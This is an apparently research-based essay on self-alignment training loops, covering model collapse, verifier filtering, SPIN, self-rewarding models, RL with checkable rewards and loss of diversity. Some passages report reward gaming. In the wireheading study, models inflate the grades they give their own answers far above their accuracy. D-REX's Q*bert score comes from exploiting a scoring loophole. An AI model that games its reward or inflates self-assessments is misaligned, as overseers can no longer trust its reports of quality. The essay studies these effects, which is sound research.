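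Keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* studies maximum likelihood training in which synthetic data is gradually added to the original set. Under standard statistical assumptions, a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even if all the original data are kept. It is hard to say which case a large neural network resembles.

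Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, analyze repeated training when every round includes some new real data. They consider a learner that estimates an average from everything seen so far and can't tell real examples from synthetic ones. If at most half of each round's data is synthetic, the squared error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone, so a tenfold reduction takes ten times as many rounds. The same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds with 75% synthetic data, and 100,000 times as many with 90%. If all the later data is synthetic, the learner would do better to ignore it and keep its first estimate.

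For classification, Amin and colleagues prove that repeatedly choosing the rule that best fits the pooled data can stall once more than half of the new labels are synthetic. Other algorithms still reach the right answer at any level of contamination, at least with unlimited computing power. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies the task of producing new valid strings and shows that a generator's own past outputs make some goals unreachable and leave others unaffected. These difficulties are smaller in self-alignment, because the developer knows which responses the model wrote and can weight them accordingly.

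The objection about replacement is also weaker for self-alignment loops. Older web data stays available when new data is added, but the developer of such a loop decides what goes into every round and could easily choose to train only on the newest responses.

### Filtering by a verifier

A verifier can bring in information that the model lacks, even if it only accepts or rejects answers. Suppose the right answer to a numerical question is 0, but the model's answers are centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A verifier that accepts answers within 0.5 of the truth passes 24% of them, with an average of 0.08. If the model is retrained on these and its answers keep the same spread, the answers accepted in the second round would average 0.006. If the verifier instead accepts answers within 2 of the truth, the first round only lowers the average to 0.72.

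*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) proves a general version for linear regression. When the verifier's tolerance is small compared with the randomness of the model's answers, each round of full fine-tuning shrinks the starting error by a constant factor. The randomness is essential because if the answers in the example had a standard deviation of 0.1, fewer than one in a million would pass. Stricter checking can also be counterproductive when fine-tuning updates only some of the parameters, because too few examples pass. These results assume the verifier measures every error exactly, which is realistic for arithmetic but not for advice.

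A verifier that has access to only part of the real data can cause collapse by itself. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) use the example of a hospital that can compare synthetic records only with its own patients' records. In their model, the data follow a normal distribution and the verifier keeps the samples closest to its local ideal. The mean moves to that ideal and the variance falls to zero, even though all the earlier data stay in the pool. The decline follows a power law, fast at first and then slow. They propose pooling reference information from several institutions without sharing the raw records, which reduced the loss of variety in their experiments.

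A calculation shows why accumulation isn't enough. Suppose a dialect makes up 8% of the original answers, all batches are the same size, and a filter halves the dialect's share in each new batch relative to what the model produces.

| Training data | Dialect after 9 rounds | After 99 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest batch only | 0.02% | Practically 0% |
| Everything so far | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Half original, half newest batch | 5.3% | 5.3% |

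As the pool grows, the original answers become a smaller fraction of it, so they protect the dialect less each round. A fixed share of original data guarantees that the dialect never falls below some minimum, as in curated retraining. Accumulating data is enough to limit the damage when the outputs are unfiltered, but when they are filtered, the developer has to keep the proportion of original data from shrinking.

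### Instruction tuning without collapse

Most of these experiments train models to imitate text or images. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to alignment. In each round, a language model writes new questions, a stronger outside model checks the answers, and the verified examples are added to all the earlier ones. Fine-tuning restarts from the same base model each round, so errors can carry over only through the data.

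Even with those safeguards, ordinary synthetic data had uneven effects. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on accumulated synthetic word problems, it improved at skills it was already good at, such as handling data and money, but got worse at some weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues call this a polarisation of competence. It resembles the loss of rare outputs, except that the decline affects poorly mastered skills rather than rare events.

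The proposed remedy, KITE, estimates which skills the model lacks, has the model write questions about them, and keeps the questions on which its plausible answers moderately disagree. On four sets of reasoning questions, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct averaged 71.1% at the start, 71.9% after training on human data and 72.9% with KITE. For the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B, the figures were 59.5%, 60.7% and 61.5%. Such a loop can therefore improve a model slightly more than training on its human data does, but much of the gain may have come from the stronger model that verified the answers.

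### Models that learn from one another

An outside source can also be another model that makes different mistakes. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split WikiText-2 among the models in groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled each group's output and divided it among the group's models again. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it had all the data. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. The groups of sixteen started badly, with a sixteenth of the data for each model, but improved over time. A single larger model collapsed more than a single small one, so scale may not solve the problem.

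Even a varied group of models needs a link to reliable data in the long run. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) studies a network of models that learn from one another's output. Errors stay under control if every model in a chain of influence gets data, directly or through other models, from a stable source. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and it also spoils any model that learns from it, even one with good data of its own. A stable source can be human data or a frozen model, since a frozen model's errors don't grow.

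### What this predicts for self-alignment

Two facts about a self-alignment loop matter most for these predictions: whether the original data stay in every round, and who checks the outputs.

| Method | Original data in later rounds | Who checks outputs | Likely outcome | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on all new outputs | None | Nobody | Rare outputs vanish, then quality falls | High over many rounds |
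| SPIN | All demonstrations | Nobody | No progressive collapse, and no lasting gain over the demonstrations | Moderate |
| Self-rewarding | None, unless the developer adds them | The model itself | Early gains, then narrowing | Moderate on direction, low on speed |
| Preference-based self-play | Only through the starting model and any KL penalty | A preference model | Higher scores from the judge, less variety | Moderate |
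| Self-play with proofs or programs | Optional | Outside software | Accuracy holds or rises, variety unprotected | High on accuracy, low on variety |

If a rare behaviour happens to be missing from a batch of model answers, SPIN's demonstrations can restore it, whereas in the collapse experiments it would have been lost. A behaviour found in 1 answer out of 50,000 still has a 37% chance of being absent from 50,000 demonstrations, but that loss happens once and doesn't build up over rounds. The chatbot-written demonstrations in the main SPIN experiment are a stable source, but they never included anything the chatbot had already dropped. Confidence in the prediction is only moderate because none of these recursion experiments used model outputs as negative examples.

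Self-rewarding training is more exposed because the model is its own verifier, so the verifier's view is as narrow as the model's. This is consistent with the findings on self-judging, where the benefit of filtering nearly disappeared within two or three rounds. A preference model trained on many people's choices has a wider view, but if those people come from one group, it resembles the hospital's verifier. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy helps in the same way as a fixed share of original data, but it does not guarantee a minimum for each behaviour.

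The speed of any narrowing is much harder to predict. The recursion experiments mostly used models with fewer than 400 million parameters, and many trained each generation from scratch. Alignment starts from a large pretrained model, makes small changes to it and usually stops after three or four rounds, so a behaviour that doesn't appear in one round's samples keeps most of its probability.

Sampling error should also be tiny over so short a run. With 50,000 responses per round, four rounds of pure resampling would reduce the chance that two responses differ in type by less than 0.01%. If a self-rewarding model becomes visibly less varied after three rounds, the cause is almost certainly selection or low-temperature sampling. A developer could check by running a second loop that picks the winning responses at random. If variety falls only in the loop with the real judge, collecting more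 samples won't help, and the judge or the share of original data would have to change.

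## Experiments on exceeding the demonstrators

Keeping the original data in training can protect a model from collapse, but it doesn't make the model better than whoever wrote that data. Self-play that trains a model to match demonstrations has produced modest gains on benchmarks. These gains show that the trained model beats other models, but not that it beats its demonstrations. In the clearest cases of a learner surpassing its demonstrators, the learner also had another way to judge its outputs, such as the rules of a game or software that checks each answer.

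### SPIN's scores in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model using the HuggingFace Open LLM Leaderboard, six tests that cover science, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics. Four rounds of SPIN raised the average score from 58.14 to 63.16. The gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78.

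The starting model had already had supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, the same collection that supplied SPIN's demonstrations. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning over those dialogues added no more than a point, so SPIN got more out of the demonstrations than repeated imitation did. SPIN was also compared with direct preference optimisation, which used about 62,000 pairs of answers judged by GPT-4. Without any new preference data, SPIN roughly matched that method after one round and overtook it after two.

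But a model can outperform another model fine-tuned on the same data and still be worse than the demonstrator that produced the data. Here the demonstrator was a chatbot, because UltraChat's responses came from OpenAI's Turbo models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably the one used, scored 7.94 on MT-Bench in results that the benchmark's creators published in 2023, more than a point above SPIN's best score.

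A direct test would show judges a SPIN answer and an UltraChat response to the same unseen prompt, without saying which is which, and count how often they preferred SPIN's. At SPIN's theoretical fixed point, judges would prefer each equally often.

### The 2026 retest

Li and colleagues ran SPIN again on newer models, with 50,000 UltraChat examples. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, SPACE (which scores each response separately), and SPIF (their own variant based on the $\chi^2$ divergence). The table shows their average results on four multiple-choice benchmarks after three rounds of self-play.

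| Training | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN and plain fine-tuning scored within 0.2 points of each other on all three models. SPIF beat fine-tuning by 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points, with the smallest lead on the largest model. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, SPIN beat fine-tuning, but SPIF scored highest. Mistral-7B solved 36.9% after fine-tuning, 39.1% after SPIN and 40.4% after SPIF, while Qwen3-4B solved 85.7%, 86.3% and 88.6% respectively.

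Part of SPIF's lead may come from tuning. Li and colleagues ran SPIN with the settings its developers recommended in 2024, but they tried three values of SPIF's reward limit on the same four benchmarks and adopted the one with the highest average. The ranking of methods is consistent enough to take seriously, but a lead of about a point is not strong evidence that the $\chi^2$ divergence is responsible.

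The pattern of gains suggests that training helped the models make better use of information they had already learned. With SPIF, Qwen3-4B improved by 5.5 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but by only 0.5 on MMLU, which depends more heavily on specialist knowledge. The model solved 84.9% of the word problems before any training on UltraChat, so the conversations in that dataset, which came from a 2023 chatbot, are unlikely to have taught it much arithmetic.

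One of the printed samples suggests that a model can learn the form of a demonstration without learning to get the facts right. The prompt asks for the best place to try traditional sweets in Jaipur. The demonstration names a shop, says where it is and mentions that it has traded for over 300 years. The starting model had recommended a market area. After one round of SPIF, the model names a "Jaipur Sweet Shop", which looks invented, gives a street corner and credits it with over 100 years in business.

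### Knowing which direction is better

Research on imitation in control tasks explains why a learner that only matches an expert can't do much better than the expert, and what removes that limit. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and that the learner doesn't know the weights. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng found a policy whose feature totals matched the expert's. Because the reward depends only on those totals, this policy does almost as well as the expert whatever the weights are, but can't do noticeably better.

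Syed and Schapire add one piece of knowledge, which is whether more of each feature is good or bad. If they flip the bad features so that more is always better, every weight is at least zero. The apprentice then plays a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the least favourable weights:

$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_w \big[w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\big]$$

Here $\psi$ is the apprentice's policy, $\mu(\psi)$ and $\mu_E$ are the vectors of feature totals for the apprentice and the expert, and the weights $w$ add up to 1. The value $v^*$ is never negative, because for any weights some policy does at least as well as the expert. When $v^*$ is positive, the apprentice beats the expert by at least $v^*$ minus a small error, even though it never learns the true weights.

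Suppose an expert driver scores 5 for safety and 5 for speed. The apprentice can drive cautiously, scoring 9 for safety and 4 for speed, or briskly, scoring 4 for safety and 9 for speed. Either style could do worse than the expert overall, depending on how the two features are weighted. If the apprentice tosses a coin before each trip to choose a style, it averages 6.5 on both features and beats the expert by 1.5 under any weights. An apprentice that matched the expert's totals would stay at 5 and 5.

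The game must specify which direction of each feature is better. If the opponent could also put weight on *less* speed, any departure from the expert's speed might count against the apprentice, so $v^*$ would be zero and the ceiling would return. Demonstrations likewise show what the expert does but not which changes would be improvements. Preference judgments can provide that information.

The algorithm outputs a mixture of the policies from all its rounds, so the guarantee applies to the average iterate, as in much of self-play theory. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee on its own. In the driving example, that is the cautious policy if safety matters more and the brisk one if speed does, but the apprentice cannot find out which matters more.

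### Ranking by added noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method for learning which play is better without asking people to rank it. D-REX first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then has it play games with different shares of its moves made at random, for example 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. More random moves should mean worse play, so D-REX ranks the games by their noise level. A network learns a reward that agrees with this ranking, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy to maximise it. The new policy could exceed the demonstrations if whatever separates slightly noisy play from very noisy play also separates excellent play from the demonstrations.

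Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games.

| Task | Best demonstration | Plain imitation | D-REX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (robot) | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
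| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong, where it lost most of its points. Its enormous Q*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so it shows successful reward-seeking more than skilful play. GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, also beat the best Hopper demonstration, with 2,700 points. GAIL's ceiling describes the ideal solution, and a real training run can end up above or below it.

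The demonstrators were programs whose training Brown and colleagues had deliberately stopped early, leaving a lot of room for improvement. The D-REX figures are also the best of three runs, selected by the true score. A developer without access to that score could not make that selection. Results varied widely on some tasks, with a standard deviation of 1,574 on Hopper.

Their theorem explains why weak demonstrators help. It guarantees that the learner passes the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy by more than

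$$\epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best policy's, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of just 0.01 adds 2 points to the required gap. The better the demonstrators already are, the more accurate the learned reward has to be.

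The method would be hard to apply to language. Random changes to a text destroy its grammar long before they make its judgement worse, so a reward model trained on noisy answers would mostly learn to score fluency. Its training would not teach it to rank a true sentence above a false one that reads equally well.

### Averaging away mistakes

Independent mistakes are easier to remove because a learner can learn from the demonstrators' disagreements. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues did this, and when sampled at a low temperature, some outplayed the people they had learned from. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned from the text of games on the website Lichess, where about a billion games were available, without ever seeing a board or the rules.

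Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to see where the gain came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position. In some positions the gain was more than 5 points, which is consistent with low temperature removing occasional blunders. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

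The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 isn't just random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the higher-rated group's moves also varied less, which leaves less disagreement for a majority vote to resolve.

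The model's chance of playing the right move depends heavily on the kind of mistake its demonstrators make. The table below gives this chance, calculated for demonstrators who find the right move 40% of the time. In the first column, their mistakes are spread evenly over six other moves. In the second, every mistake is the same tempting move.

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
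| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Averaging removes scattered mistakes because no single wrong move gets as many votes as the right one, but it strengthens a shared mistake, which gets the most votes. If positions of the second type made up less than 60% of the total, lowering the temperature to near zero would still raise average accuracy, but the model would make each remaining error every time. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that low temperature lets a model beat its best demonstrator exactly when always giving the most common answer would.

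A larger panel of judges makes the majority's verdict more predictable, whether the judges tend to be right or wrong. If each of 101 people has an independent 60% chance of recognising the better answer, the majority recognises it about 98% of the time. If a deceptive answer has an independent 60% chance of fooling each of them, the majority is fooled about 98% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, though this test didn't compare the models with human experts. They call the effect denoising and say it isn't evidence that models can devise solutions a human expert couldn't.

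### Go, Diplomacy and shared conventions

AlphaGo Zero, the best-known case of self-play going beyond human examples, learned Go without any. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how its neural network began with random play. Before each move, a search looked ahead through possible continuations and usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training made the network imitate the search's choices and predict the winner, and the improved network then made later searches stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

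Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play network was beating it within a day.

The search gave AlphaGo Zero a target that improves along with the learner, which SPIN lacks. That target was reliable because the rules of Go determine who won, however strange the moves look. Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent, so a program that gets close to one by playing itself doesn't need to know how people play.

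The board game Diplomacy is different because its seven players can't get far without cooperating. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent without human data on the "no-press" version, where players can't exchange messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves. Their methods reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the full game, the agent's strategy was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman Diplomacy.

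The rules of Diplomacy decide the winner as clearly as the rules of Go, so an outside checker isn't always sufficient. It also matters whether success depends on other people's expectations. If walkers in one town pass each other on the left and walkers in another pass on the right, each convention works in its own town, but a visitor who has practised only at home will still bump into people. Self-play can find a convention, but nothing in it favours the one that people already use.

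Bakhtin and colleagues dealt with this in 2022 by adding a penalty for moving away from a policy that imitates human players, much like the KL penalty in alignment training. They entered two of the resulting agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Here the human data helped the agents exceed human players by keeping their strategies compatible with the people they played with.

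Conversation is closer to Diplomacy than to Go. A reply is only useful if the reader understands it as the writer intended, so a language model that practised only with copies of itself could develop habits that work well with the copies but badly with people. This is a reason to keep a human reference policy even when the demonstrations are mediocre.

### Models that grade themselves

Self-rewarding models rely on their own grades because they have no rules for determining a winner. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B with supervised fine-tuning, then for two rounds on pairs of responses it had graded itself. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.94% after fine-tuning, 15.38% after the first round of self-graded training and 20.44% after the second. In direct comparisons, the final model beat a model trained only on the 3,200 human demonstrations 62.5% of the time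 and lost 9.8% of the time.

As with SPIN, the opponent was a model trained on the demonstrations, not the people who wrote them. Performance improved on most kinds of request but not on mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. The process was not fully self-contained, because they used another company's model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop each round of training.

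Later experiments disagree about how long self-grading keeps working. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that earlier methods soon stop improving the model because they train it to write answers but not to judge them. The paper adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its judgments of one answer and picks the more accurate one. These choices become training data for judging. To correct for the judge's preference for long answers, the paper chooses the shortest of the highly graded responses as the winner and the longest of the poorly graded ones as the loser.

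Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 22.9%. Four rounds of self-rewarding with the length correction raised it to 35.5%, but the last round added only 0.6 points. With the meta-judge, it reached 39.4%. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, which relies on an outside preference model, had reached 38.8% from the same starting model, so on this measure a model's own judgment was as useful as an outside judge's.

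*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) got a much worse result with Mistral-7B. When the model graded its own answers in writing, its length-controlled win rate fell from 26.74% to 24.01% over successive rounds. An outside reward model worked better, and so did the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. The latter result suggests that Mistral-7B had useful information about quality that its written grades didn't reflect well. The paper's own method, which makes the internal reward models more consistent with one another, did best, beating even the outside reward model. Whether self-grading helps therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and on how its judgments are obtained.

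These win rates don't measure whether a model's grades are becoming more generous. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested the setup most exposed to this problem, in which a model answers a question, grades its answer between 0 and 1, and receives the grade as its reward. The easiest way for the model to earn the full reward is to give any answer a grade of 1. The researchers trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for 500 rounds each on arithmetic, film review classification and one-sentence news summaries.

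Llama-3.1-8B soon graded its own summaries at about 0.95, while their measured accuracy was about 0.05. When an external measure set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Self-assigned grades exceeded accuracy by as much as 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades but still learned to get 75% of the arithmetic right.

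In a comparison condition, Africa and Ting also had models grade themselves while the external measure set the reward. On summaries, the grades were still about 0.55 too high, so more than half of the 0.92 inflation was overconfidence that the models showed without any reward for it. The accuracy figure is rough because it measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version, and a good summary in different words would score poorly.

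Self-rewarding loops like the one Yuan and colleagues built are less vulnerable to inflated grades, because they use grades only to rank answers to the same prompt. Adding a point to every grade would leave the ranking unchanged. But grades stop at five, and a model that gave every answer a five would produce only ties. The method discards ties, so training would run out of pairs. Inflating the grades of only some answers is more dangerous because it can change which answer wins, as the preference for long answers does.

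### Do checkable rewards add abilities?

Training with a reward from an outside checker avoids this problem. Developers now routinely train models on mathematics and programming tasks that software can mark, a practice called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It clearly raises scores, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers argued about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

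The dispute concerns pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, then pass@$k$ is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an influential study which found that this kind of training often raises pass@1 without raising pass@$k$ for large $k$, and sometimes lowers pass@$k$ for large $k$. On this view, training mostly moves probability toward solutions the original model could already find.

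A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be right. Before training, a model solves one problem on 20% of tries and a second on 0.5%, and it never solves a third.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First problem, one try | 20% | 80% |
| Second problem, one try | 0.5% | 0% |
| Third problem, one try | 0% | 0% |
| *Average, one try* | *7%* | *27%* |
| *Average, 1,000 tries* | *66%* | *33%* |

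The model seems four times as good to someone who asks each question once, but it has lost half its range for someone who can make 1,000 attempts and check them. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in models that filtered their own answers, so an outside checker doesn't by itself prevent the loss.

One reason to expect a limit is that the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, because no attempt earns a reward. With 16 attempts per problem, a solution that the model finds once in 1,000 tries has less than a 2% chance of appearing. The model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems that most need a new approach.

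Other findings also favour the sceptics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models already check their work and backtrack from mistakes before reinforcement learning, and that the training mainly teaches them *when* to do so. In one study it describes, starting a Qwen3 model's answers with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without any training, so the model must already have had the ability that the cue brought out.

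*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that training on small tasks a model can already solve sometimes lets it combine them into long chains of reasoning that were previously absent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model past its original limit. Both approaches get around the missing signal by starting with problems where some attempts succeed.

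The arithmetic of long chains makes this plausible. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It completes the whole chain about once in a million tries. If practice on single steps raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it completes the chain 36% of the time. The original model would probably fail all of 1,000 attempts, so the chain would count as a new ability under the pass@$k$ test, even though the training only made existing steps more reliable.

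The two sides partly disagree about what to call the same change. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so "the original model could already do this" is nearly always true in a sense that has no practical value. A more useful question is how many attempts the original model would have needed. If a few hundred would have been enough, the training has saved time, but if it would have taken more than anyone could ever run, the training has made something newly possible, whatever its mechanism. The published measurements mostly cover the first case, and in October 2026 *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as open.

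### Results that nobody had found

An outside checker can also confirm that a model has exceeded every human example. In *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023), Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a system called FunSearch to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three points lie on a line. A language model wrote short programs to build such sets, and ordinary software ran each program and measured the result. The best programs went back into the model's prompt as a starting point for new ones. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496.

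The model can't have copied this result from a demonstration, because no demonstration of it existed. The result therefore exceeds the demonstrators in the strict sense, which neither majority voting nor a higher benchmark score establishes. It doesn't show that the model worked independently of human knowledge, because the researchers wrote the main part of the program and the model wrote only the rule that decides which points to try first.

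Self-play training didn't produce the result either. FunSearch reused the model's earlier programs only as prompts and never trained the model further. The result also doesn't settle the dispute about checkable rewards. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of writing a record-breaking program will almost certainly write at least one in ten million attempts, and a checker will pick it out, even if training never made the model more reliable.

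Without the checker, that program would be lost among the failures. So would an unusually wise piece of advice that a model produced once in a million replies. A preference judge might recognise the advice or prefer something more familiar, and no software can determine which happened.

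## Experiments on diversity and rare behaviours

A judge or a checker can pick out a rare good response only if the model still produces it. Many experiments show that training a model on its own outputs makes it more accurate and less varied, but nearly all of them use mathematics, coding or puzzles. Few experiments seem to have directly measured variety in preference-based self-play, which matters more for ordinary conversation. The most direct measurement shows only a slight loss of variety over three rounds, and an increase with a KL penalty.

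### What each measure counts

The easiest measure of diversity to record during training is *policy entropy*, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. It can be high when only the wording varies, such as "so", "thus" or "hence" in the same argument, and close to zero when the model uses different methods. Suppose the first token of a 1,000-token proof decides between two methods with equal probability, and every later token is nearly certain. The first token contributes 0.69 nats, so the average is only about 0.0007 nats per token, although each method appears in half the proofs.

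Other measures compare finished texts. *Self-BLEU* measures how much the wording of one sample overlaps with that of the others, so a lower score means more variety. It doesn't detect ideas repeated in different words. Researchers get closer to comparing meaning by using a second network to turn each text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and then comparing the embeddings. The *Vendi score* converts the similarities between them into an effective number of distinct types. The score is only as good as the embeddings, which may represent two word problems as distinct because they mention different objects, even when both need the same calculation.

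Pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, measures the variety of a model's attempts indirectly, through whether they solve the problem. Training can raise one-try accuracy while lowering pass@$k$ for large $k$, as in the earlier example with three problems.

This measure has two weaknesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time, so a high score may reflect uncertainty rather than breadth. The measure also gives the same score to a model that can produce one proof of each theorem and a model that can produce five.

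For contested questions, *opinion coverage* compares a model's answers with the spread of views in some population. Entropy can't replace it, because a 60/40 split and a 40/60 split have the same entropy. But coverage depends on what counts as an answer. If a model sets out both sides of a debate in every reply, it covers both views with no variation between samples. Picking survey options at random also covers every view, even if the model can't argue for any of them.

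### Why common answers gain in self-distillation

In *self-distillation*, one model acts as both teacher and student. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a version in which the student writes several answers to a question and a checker marks the correct ones. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's past parameters, and its prompt includes one of the correct answers. Training moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker gives one score for the whole answer.

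With a checker that only accepts or rejects, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If one correct method was twice as common as another before training, it remains twice as common afterwards. Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive a different ideal result for self-distillation:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_d\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y|x,d)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]\right)$$

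Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $d$ is a correct answer used as a demonstration, and $\beta$ is the weight of a KL penalty. The logarithm measures how much more probable $y$ becomes when the model is given $d$. Correctness now enters the formula only through the choice of demonstrations.

Common methods gain because they supply most of the demonstrations, and each demonstration favours answers that resemble it. Suppose two correct methods have shares of 67% and 33%, and seeing either one quadruples its odds against the other. Two thirds of the demonstrations favour the common method and one third favour the other, so on average the common method's odds grow by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. Without a KL penalty, its share rises to 76%. If each updated model supplies the next teacher and the next demonstrations, the share rises to 87%, 95% and 98% over the next three rounds. Any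 initial lead grows in this way, although two methods with exactly equal shares would stay equal.

The derivation assumes a fixed teacher, but real training updates the teacher, which should strengthen the feedback loop. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 100 actions, in which two groups of actions earned the same reward. Self-distillation collapsed to whichever group was slightly more likely under the starting policy, at every penalty strength they tried. Reinforcement learning kept both groups whenever it had a KL penalty.

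### Path-finding and science tests

The main experiment gives a language model a map in words and asks for a route to a named target. Several chains of nodes lead out from a central point, and each chain contains one kind of thing, such as birds or fruits. Two chains end at a node with the target's name, so several routes are correct. In the training maps, some correct routes have 11 nodes and others have 15, which could lead the model to learn only the short ones.

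The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,000 such maps and compared self-distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers and favours those that score above the group's average. To measure route variety directly, they counted the kinds of thing that appeared in 64 attempts at the same map. Self-distillation had good accuracy on a single attempt, and the highest of all the methods on maps with longer routes. But its attempts covered the fewest kinds of thing, and extra attempts solved few additional maps.

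This loss hurt performance on a harder set of maps, where broken links on the chains to one of the two targets meant that a model needed more than the routes it used most often. The self-distilled model failed almost completely. GRPO's variety was also fairly low, but adding a bonus for attempts that used different chains from the rest of their group raised it substantially.

More varied demonstrations didn't solve the problem. The researchers took correct routes from models trained with the diversity bonus and put them in the teacher's prompt, using several sets with different amounts of variety, but the students still produced little variety with every set. Unlike SPIN, which directly raises the probability of each demonstration, self-distillation only scores the student's own attempts, so it doesn't directly raise the probability of a route the student never tries.

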